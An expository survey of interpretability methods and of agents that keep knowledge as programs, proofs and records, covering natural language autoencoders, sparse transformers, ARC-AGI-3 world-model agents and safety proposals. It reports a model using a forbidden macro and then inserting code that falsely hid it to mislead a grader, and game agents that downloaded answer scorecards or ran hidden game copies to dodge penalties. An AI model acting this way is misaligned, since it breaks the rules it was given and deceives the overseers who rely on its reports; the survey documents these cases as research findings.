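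In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had to write the second. Before the model began writing, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. The method also helped explain why early versions of Claude sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was Russian, and the researchers then found faulty training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers.

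The details are often false. For one text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on themes that recur across several positions and check them by other means.

Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that a description can identify a state without explaining it. A library's shelf mark leads to exactly one book but doesn't describe the plot. Similarly, the word "rabbit" might be enough to recover the activations whether they hold a plan to write "rabbit" or only a memory of having read about a rabbit. Changing the description changes the rhyme, which partly answers the objection because it shows that the state affects what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the state is a plan.

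A related worry is that the verbaliser mostly summarises the text the model is reading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a finding by Anurin that publicly released versions largely do this. But *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned to conceal a different word. The verbaliser gave a different answer for each model when the text was identical, so it must have used something in the activations besides the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered the secret word from most such models by describing how their activations differed from the original model's.

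The output is easy to read, but it describes only one layer at one position. It may therefore show which rhyme Claude has planned without giving a rule for choosing rhymes.

### Rules, formulas and programs

Some methods ignore the inside of the network and look for rules that give the same answers. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) starts with random sets of if-then rules and scores each set by how often it agrees with the network. It then swaps rules between the best sets and mutates them, and an optional second score favours sets with fewer conditions. The method doesn't need the original training data, because the network can label random inputs instead.

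The researchers tested the method on small networks for three medical data sets. The rules were often more accurate than rules evolved directly from the data, and sometimes more accurate than the network. A doctor might welcome this, but rules that are more accurate than the network must disagree with it on some cases, so they don't fully describe it. Even perfect agreement would show only that the network's outputs conform to the rules, not that the network uses the rules to produce them.

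Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data by trying combinations of operations and favouring short formulas. It works best on a part of a network that computes a single quantity. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained networks to predict how simulated particles move, while limiting how much information could pass between each pair of particles. They then fitted formulas to that information and recovered the force laws. A similar search failed to recover Newton's law from the orbit transformer's predictions.

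The Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which Barez and colleagues list among the readable designs, has parts that suit this search. Each connection applies a learned curve to one number, and the units only add the results. Four logarithmic curves would be enough for the balance scale, though someone would still have to recognise them as logarithms.

Program synthesis goes further and produces code. Eric Michaud and colleagues automated it for small recurrent networks in 2024. Their system converts a trained network's hidden activations into whole numbers or bits, searches for a formula for each update, and writes the result as Python. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. Language models also converted the Breakout network written by GPT-6 Astra back into Python, but the network's weights were unusually tidy.

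### Proofs that measure an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much an explanation of a network captures by using it to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high minimum accuracy with little calculation.

In one study, 151 small transformers were trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4, so with 40, 39, 12 and 5 as inputs, 40 gets about 77% of the attention.

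One can prove the accuracy without any explanation by checking all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. Knowing that the order of the numbers hardly matters, and that attending and copying are separate steps, allows a much shorter proof. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and uses them to cover the rest. A still shorter proof uses more of the explanation:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
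|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate steps | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee falls because the weights contain small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover. A proof has to allow for these combining in the worst possible way, even if they rarely do. The score also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Leaving out one mathematical technique lowered it from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same amount of computation.

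*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, whatever technique produced it. But people have so far written the proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to using them on larger models.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, asks for an estimate instead of a proof. Its *AlgZoo* treats an explanation as a way to estimate a network's loss from its mechanism. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes such estimates for wide networks with random weights, and they are better than those from running the networks on random inputs. Trained networks are harder, and ARC has failed to fully understand one with only 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of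 ten numbers.

### Concept bottlenecks

Difficulties of this kind are a reason to train networks that need less analysis. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. One network looks at a photograph of a bird and predicts properties that people have labelled, such as wing colour and beak shape. A second network has to name the species from those predictions alone. When both train together, the loss is

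*L* = *L*(species) + λ *L*(concepts)

If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct it and the second network will use the correction.

The bottleneck can carry more information than its labels describe. Suppose a model for the balance scale has two concepts, "more weights on the left" and "farther out on the left". For three weights at distance 4 on the left against five at distance 2 on the right, the correct values are no and yes, and the left side goes down. For one weight at distance 5 against five at distance 2, the correct values are the same, but the right side goes down. A second network given only these yes-or-no values couldn't get both problems right, because its input would be identical for both.

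In practice, the first network usually passes probabilities to the second. Training might lead it to give "more weights on the left" a probability of 0.4 in the first problem and 0.1 in the second. Both count as "no", but the second network can use the difference to choose a side, which researchers call leakage. The label then describes only part of the information in the number, and a user who "corrects" 0.4 to 0 will change the answer without seeing why.

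Designers can reduce leakage by rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1, or by training the first network on the concepts alone. Accuracy then depends on whether the list of concepts is complete. The missing concept here is torque, and the designer would already have to know the rule to include it. With language models, researchers can let a network learn its own concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a method by Huang and colleagues that answers questions about a model's activations after passing them through a small set of learned concepts. Someone then has to find out what those concepts mean, as with a sparse autoencoder.

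### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers don't need a list of concepts. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually tightening the limit until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A unit with few connections can't easily spread one concept over many other units.

They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss low. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

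The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early unit responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Disabling such circuits badly damaged performance on their tasks, while disabling the rest of the network did not. Gao and colleagues caution that this test is imperfect because they disabled a unit by fixing it at its average activity, so it still passed on a constant value.

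A more impressive test involved a circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. From this mechanism, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this mistake, which the original tasks had not revealed, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

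A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Larger models improve the balance between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined what single weights do across all the text, instead of in one task. An automated procedure found readable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss in the sparse models, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models.

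### Networks that are formulas

Logic-based networks are stricter, because every unit has to correspond to a logical operation. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic in which truth ranges from 0 to 1:

*x* and *y* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

*x* or *y* = min(1, *x* + *y*)

not *x* = 1 − *x*

A unit that limits its total to the range from 0 to 1 computes "and" if and only if both its weights are 1 and its bias is −1. With a bias of 0, it computes "or". Changing a weight to −1 and adjusting the bias to match negates that input. Training begins with ordinary fractional weights and gradually forces them to whole numbers. A program then extracts the formula from the network, starting from the inputs. Some units still don't match any operation, so the program substitutes the closest one.

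On MONK-3, a benchmark about classifying imaginary robots, this produced a formula equivalent to "the body is not octagonal and the jacket is not blue". It was right 97.2% of the time. Leandro describes it as the true rule, but the benchmark's actual rule also accepts octagonal robots that have a green jacket and hold a sword. These are 12 of the 432 possible robots, which accounts for the missing 2.8%. The formula could still describe the network exactly.

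Leandro tested different ways of forcing the weights to whole numbers on six small data sets, and none was best on all of them. In 2023 Dan Friedman and colleagues used a similar idea to train small transformers that a program could convert into Python. Neither approach has produced a network close to the size of a modern language model.

### Readable models and large models

Researchers now apply methods that analyse a finished network to the largest models. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, then added a line of code that falsely indicated it hadn't. The autoencoder's descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. Findings like this give researchers something specific to investigate, but each concerns a single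 episode, and the methods used reconstruct the activations only in part.

Sparse and logic-based networks give shorter and more general statements, but about much smaller models. Their parts are also better separated. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 the circuit uses, so a person can study it almost in isolation. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier method that built circuits from autoencoder features and needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. The weight-sparse circuit consists of the model's own weights, so its description doesn't depend on a replacement model.

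But anyone who wants to understand an existing model would have to study the sparse one in its place. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

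These are two hand-picked examples in a small model. Building a sparse counterpart for everything a frontier model does would take too much compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest building one for only a narrow range of its behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

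## Keeping knowledge outside the network as programs and records

Engineers can also have a network write down its conclusions as rules, which they test with ordinary software where possible before storing the result in a file. A person or another program can then read the file, correct a single line, or give it to a newer model.

### A simulator from fifty moves

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had GPT-4 write Python programs that predict the effects of actions. One of their tests was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their system works in a loop:

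1. The agent tries some random actions. It records the state before each one, the reward and the state after it.
2. GPT-4 reads a sample of these records and writes one function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward.
3. Ordinary software runs both functions on every recorded action and compares the predictions with what happened.
4. If any prediction is wrong, GPT-4 receives its code together with the failed cases and repairs it.
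5. A planning program searches the simulator for actions that lead to a reward. The agent carries them out, and the results join the records.

Suppose the first program's only rule is that the player moves one square unless a wall is in the way. The player stands in column 2, a box stands in column 3, and the player moves right. The program puts both in column 3, but the record shows the box in column 4, so GPT-4 adds a rule that the box also moves if the square beyond it is free. In a later record, the player pushes against two boxes in a row and nothing moves. The program predicts this correctly only if it doesn't count a square with a box on it as free.

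Many programs fit a short record, so Tang and colleagues also required the simulator to contain at least one sequence of actions that leads to a reward. An agent told to open a door with a key, but never yet rewarded, might get a program that predicts a reward for touching the key. This guess may be wrong, but testing it brings the agent to the key.

They proved that an agent of this kind needs at most

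*D* × (*K* + 1)

actions to reach its goal. Here *D* is the largest number of moves that the shortest route between any two states can take, and *K* is the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the others. If *D* is 20 and *K* is 5, the limit is 120 actions. Each failed plan costs at most *D* actions and supplies an observation that the earlier ones didn't imply. The proof assumes a perfect planner and a correct program among the candidates.

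WorldCoder built its Sokoban simulator over its first 50 actions, and the simulator also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning took over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. WorldCoder had an advantage, because it uses GPT-4, whose training data included text about Sokoban. But that wasn't enough by itself, since a language model that chose each move directly solved only about 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder also succeeded after the researchers added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them. It still failed on levels with five or more boxes, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the planner, not the simulator's rules.

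*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar system that searches through a tree of candidate programs. Later systems covered in the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) turn written game rules into Python simulators or represent websites as finite automata. In all of these systems, the language model writes the code but doesn't have to simulate the world itself, so the same action in the same state always gets the same prediction.

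### Games without instructions

WorldCoder's task was easier because its worlds were deterministic and it received each state as a list of named objects with coordinates. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) argue in *OPINE-World* that such methods fail when nobody supplies the objects and the goal.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, supplies neither. (The foundation is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center.) The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. If people needed *h* actions for a level and the agent needed *a*, the level scores

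100 × (*h*/*a*)²,

up to a limit of 115. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25. Leading models scored below 1% in March, according to Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, whose own agent reached 58% by writing and testing simulators.

In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) ask for a program with four functions. The first works out a level's starting state from its first picture, the second updates the state after an action, the third draws the picture the state should produce, and the fourth recognises a win or loss. Keeping the state separate from the picture matters because a picture can leave out part of the state. In a game with a scrolling view, for example, two identical pictures may show different places, so the program has to keep track of how far the view has moved.

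One game displays the remaining moves as a bar of 64 cells. If one cell goes dark after the first move, the player may have started with 43 to 127 moves. If two more go dark after the second, the range shrinks to 43 to 51. A Tycho program can list the alternatives for the next picture or leave uncertain cells blank, and the test then checks only the cells the program has filled in.

Tycho scored 100 on the 25 public games with either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 finished all 183 levels with 61% fewer actions than the human baseline. But more accurate simulators didn't always improve play. When Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agent, automatic repair after every failed test made the simulators much more accurate, yet the agent scored 83, compared with 88 when it decided when to ask for repairs. A simulator can reproduce every recorded move and still encode the wrong goal. Each figure comes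 from a single run, so some of the gap may be luck.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested which parts of such a system matter. The simplest version had to keep notes in plain text. The second also had to maintain a simulator, the third got regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules, and the fourth also had to reproduce every recorded picture exactly.

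| Model and reasoning effort | Text notes | + simulator | + simplifying | + exact tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a simulator clearly helped in only one of the four settings. The version with exact tests always came first, but it also received ready-made templates and testing software, so the tests may not explain its whole advantage. Using a better model usually mattered more than any of these differences. With text notes, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort finished every public level and scored 96, close to the 99 it got with exact tests, and the token cost was less than a third as high.

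The results count against the idea that an agent must keep its knowledge as a working program, but not against explicit knowledge in general, since people can read text notes too. All four versions could also run short scripts.

Some of the gains from such systems come from memory alone. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on its own and 85% inside a harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory. The agents saved simulator code in 22 of the 25 games. But in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model's scores tripled without a simulator when its harness retained earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

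The newest models need even less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on semi-private games with a standard harness that lets it carry notes forward. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own software. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with such an adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

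### Repeated fragments as concepts

Tycho starts every game with an empty folder, so a rule about keys and doors from one game can't help in the next. Library learning is a way to carry such rules over. The best-known system is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021. DreamCoder solves many small programming tasks, looks for code fragments that recur in its solutions, and adds the useful ones to its language as new commands. A neural network learns to predict which commands are likely to help with a given task, and this speeds up the next round of search.

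DreamCoder chooses fragments by how much they reduce the combined length of the library and all the solutions. Suppose a fragment of ten symbols occurs in two solutions. Writing it out both times takes 20 symbols. Defining it once under a one-symbol name takes 11, and using the name twice brings the total to 13. If the fragment occurs only once, defining and using it takes 12 symbols, two more than writing it out. A fragment therefore becomes a concept only if it covers several cases, as a regularity must.

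New commands can build on earlier ones. DreamCoder first learned a command for the largest number in a list, then one for the *n*th largest, which let it sort a list by finding the largest, the second largest and so on. The same sorting program would be far too long to find by search if it were written only in the basic commands.

A later system, LILO, added a language model that helps write the programs and gives each new command a name and a description. The names make the library easier to read but, like variable names, could be wrong. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) applies the idea to games. Its agent, TheoryCoder-2, learns reusable planning concepts from experience, whereas its predecessor relied on people to provide them. TheoryCoder-2 also needed less experience than WorldCoder.

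### Nine hundred million nodes

A simulator suits knowledge about how a situation changes. For separate facts, the usual format is a knowledge graph, in which nodes stand for things and labelled links for relations, such as "Paris – capital of – France". Gao and colleagues, who proposed the record format used for the torque rule, describe the progress from Cyc, which people wrote by hand, to the ATLAS graphs, which language models built from more than 50 million documents. The ATLAS graphs have over 900 million nodes and 5.9 billion links.

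Wikidata, which people maintain, has a fixed list of relations. The ATLAS graphs let a relation be any phrase and sort things into categories afterwards. This works better on messy text, but one document may yield "is the capital of" and another "is the seat of government of", so a program that searches for the first phrase can miss the second. Each link is easy to read, but a person reading one node per second without a break would need more than 28 years to read all the nodes.

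Companies replace AI agents within months, and what an agent has learned usually disappears with it or stays in a memory that only its own system uses. Gao and colleagues propose a shared knowledge layer that belongs to no single model. Agents contribute what they find, the layer's software merges and generalises it, and other agents use the result and report how well it worked.

For example, the raw log of a failed online purchase only records what happened. From many such logs, the layer might derive the rule that an agent should check the order history before retrying a checkout that timed out after payment. Models other than the one that wrote the rule must be able to read it, so it can't be stored as a list of numbers that only one network can interpret.

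This is a proposal, not a working system. Gao and colleagues consider the merging and generalising step the bottleneck, and they say the layer must beat a baseline of agents that work directly on the raw records. That baseline is strong. Lehmann and colleagues' PRO-LONG saves every observation and action in one log and lets the agent search it with ordinary tools. It scored 94.6 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in one pass with Claude Fable 5, without maintaining any model of the game.

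A single game has a short log, though, and only one agent needs it. If thousands of agents had to search millions of logs, condensing them once could save a lot of work. But the summary could omit a condition that somebody later needs, and then the raw log would be the better source.

### Proofs that software checks

Knowledge that can be proved can be tested much more strictly. In the proof assistant Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

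On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem concerns two quantities that can be calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are

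determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For a table with 20 rows, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes roughly 20³, or 8,000, steps. The theorem implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

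The Lean version makes explicit nearly everything that matters for reuse. The theorem lists its conditions, the proof names the results it depends on, and other proofs can cite the theorem. A person still has to check that the formal definition of "permanent" is the usual one, but definitions are short compared with proofs. But someone can follow every line of a long proof without seeing why it works. Whatever allowed the model to find the proof is also still in its weights.

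Proofs about the physical world also depend on assumptions that software cannot prove. Software can check that the torque rule implies that a certain beam will tip, but only measurements can support the rule itself.

### Safety guarantees and world models

Several safety proposals depend on this combination of a world model and a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a system with three components. A world model predicts how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof could instead establish an upper limit on the probability of harm. The paper distinguishes several grades of world model, from trained simulators that nobody can read to causal models that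 human experts have fully audited.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has no goals of its own. One part generates theories that explain the observations, and another uses them to answer questions. Instead of trusting the best theory, it averages over all of them:

*P*(harm) = Σ *P*(theory) × *P*(harm according to that theory)

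Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies that an action carries a 1% risk, and another has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 50% risk. The weighted average risk is 0.009 + 0.05, or about 6%, nearly six times what the more probable theory implies.

Both papers set out research programmes, not finished systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme on the first approach in 2024, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue the second. The game-playing agents of 2026 can now write something like the first component for a small world, but their methods are poorly suited to guarantees. WorldCoder is biased towards simulators in which a reward is within reach, whereas a safety check should cover those in which something goes wrong. Tycho plans with one simulator at a time, even when several fit the evidence. Rodionov emphasises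 that passing the replay test shows only that a simulator agrees with the moves on record. Any mistakes the simulator makes about untried moves would carry over into a proof based on it.

### What stays in the weights

The knowledge in a program can be explicit even though the agent that writes and uses the program is still a network. Tycho's agent can ignore its simulator, and it scored best when it could decide when to have the simulator repaired. Reading the simulator therefore shows what the agent expects from each action, but not which action it will take.

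Rodionov's early tests show how much this can leave out. The software around the games exposed the games' real names, and one agent appears to have used them to download a published scorecard or similar material. Another seems to have started a second copy of its game in which to try moves without penalty. Neither plan would have appeared in a perfect simulator of the game. Rodionov later closed these loopholes and discarded the results.

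The problem is smaller in WorldCoder. Once the simulator is finished, a planning program chooses the actions, apart from a few random ones, and GPT-4 is used again only if a prediction fails or the goal changes. An engineer can then trace almost every move to the code. This works only where planning software is good enough to choose the actions.

### Programs that outgrow their readers

Some AI safety researchers argue that systems that learn by keeping readable records will tend to become unreadable as they improve. A system rewarded for its predictions gains nothing by keeping its records clear, and in a complicated world the records that give the best predictions may be enormous. For example, a model asked to write a program that recognises handwritten digits could fill a Python file with thousands of fitted numbers, making the program effectively a neural network.

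The simulators for ARC-AGI-3 haven't reached that point. The 22 that NVIDIA's agents saved have about 4,400 lines in total, or 200 per game. But keeping them tidy takes effort. Under Rodionov's exact tests, an agent could patch a picture it couldn't explain, and the software had to flag every patch as a sign of a missing rule. The version with tests and regular simplification used two to three times as many tokens as the one with text notes.

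Simplifying also raised the score in three of the four settings, so clarity and performance don't always conflict. Simplifying is most likely to improve both when a short rule exists, because a rule shared across levels also covers levels the agent hasn't seen. These games have short rules because people wrote them as programs.

### Cameras instead of grids

Every cell in an ARC-AGI-3 grid has exactly one of 16 colours, so software can compare a predicted grid with the real one cell by cell. Two photographs of the same room never match exactly, so a simulator would fail this comparison on every frame. The test would need to allow for noise, and the simulator might have to predict probabilities. Lehmann and colleagues mention a system called PoE-World that combines many small programs to handle random events outside grids. Natural images are harder still, and Lehmann, whose Python programs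 outplayed networks with written weights, suggests them as a test because nobody can specify exactly how to perceive them.

A common approach is to divide the work between a program and a network. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state and rules of a visual world in a program, and a learned video model turns the state into realistic pictures. An agent that acts in a real room needs the reverse, a network that turns pictures into a state. If that network fails to detect the steam above a mug, a program with a correct rule for counting mugs without steam will still give the wrong number, and fixing the error requires retraining or replacing the network.
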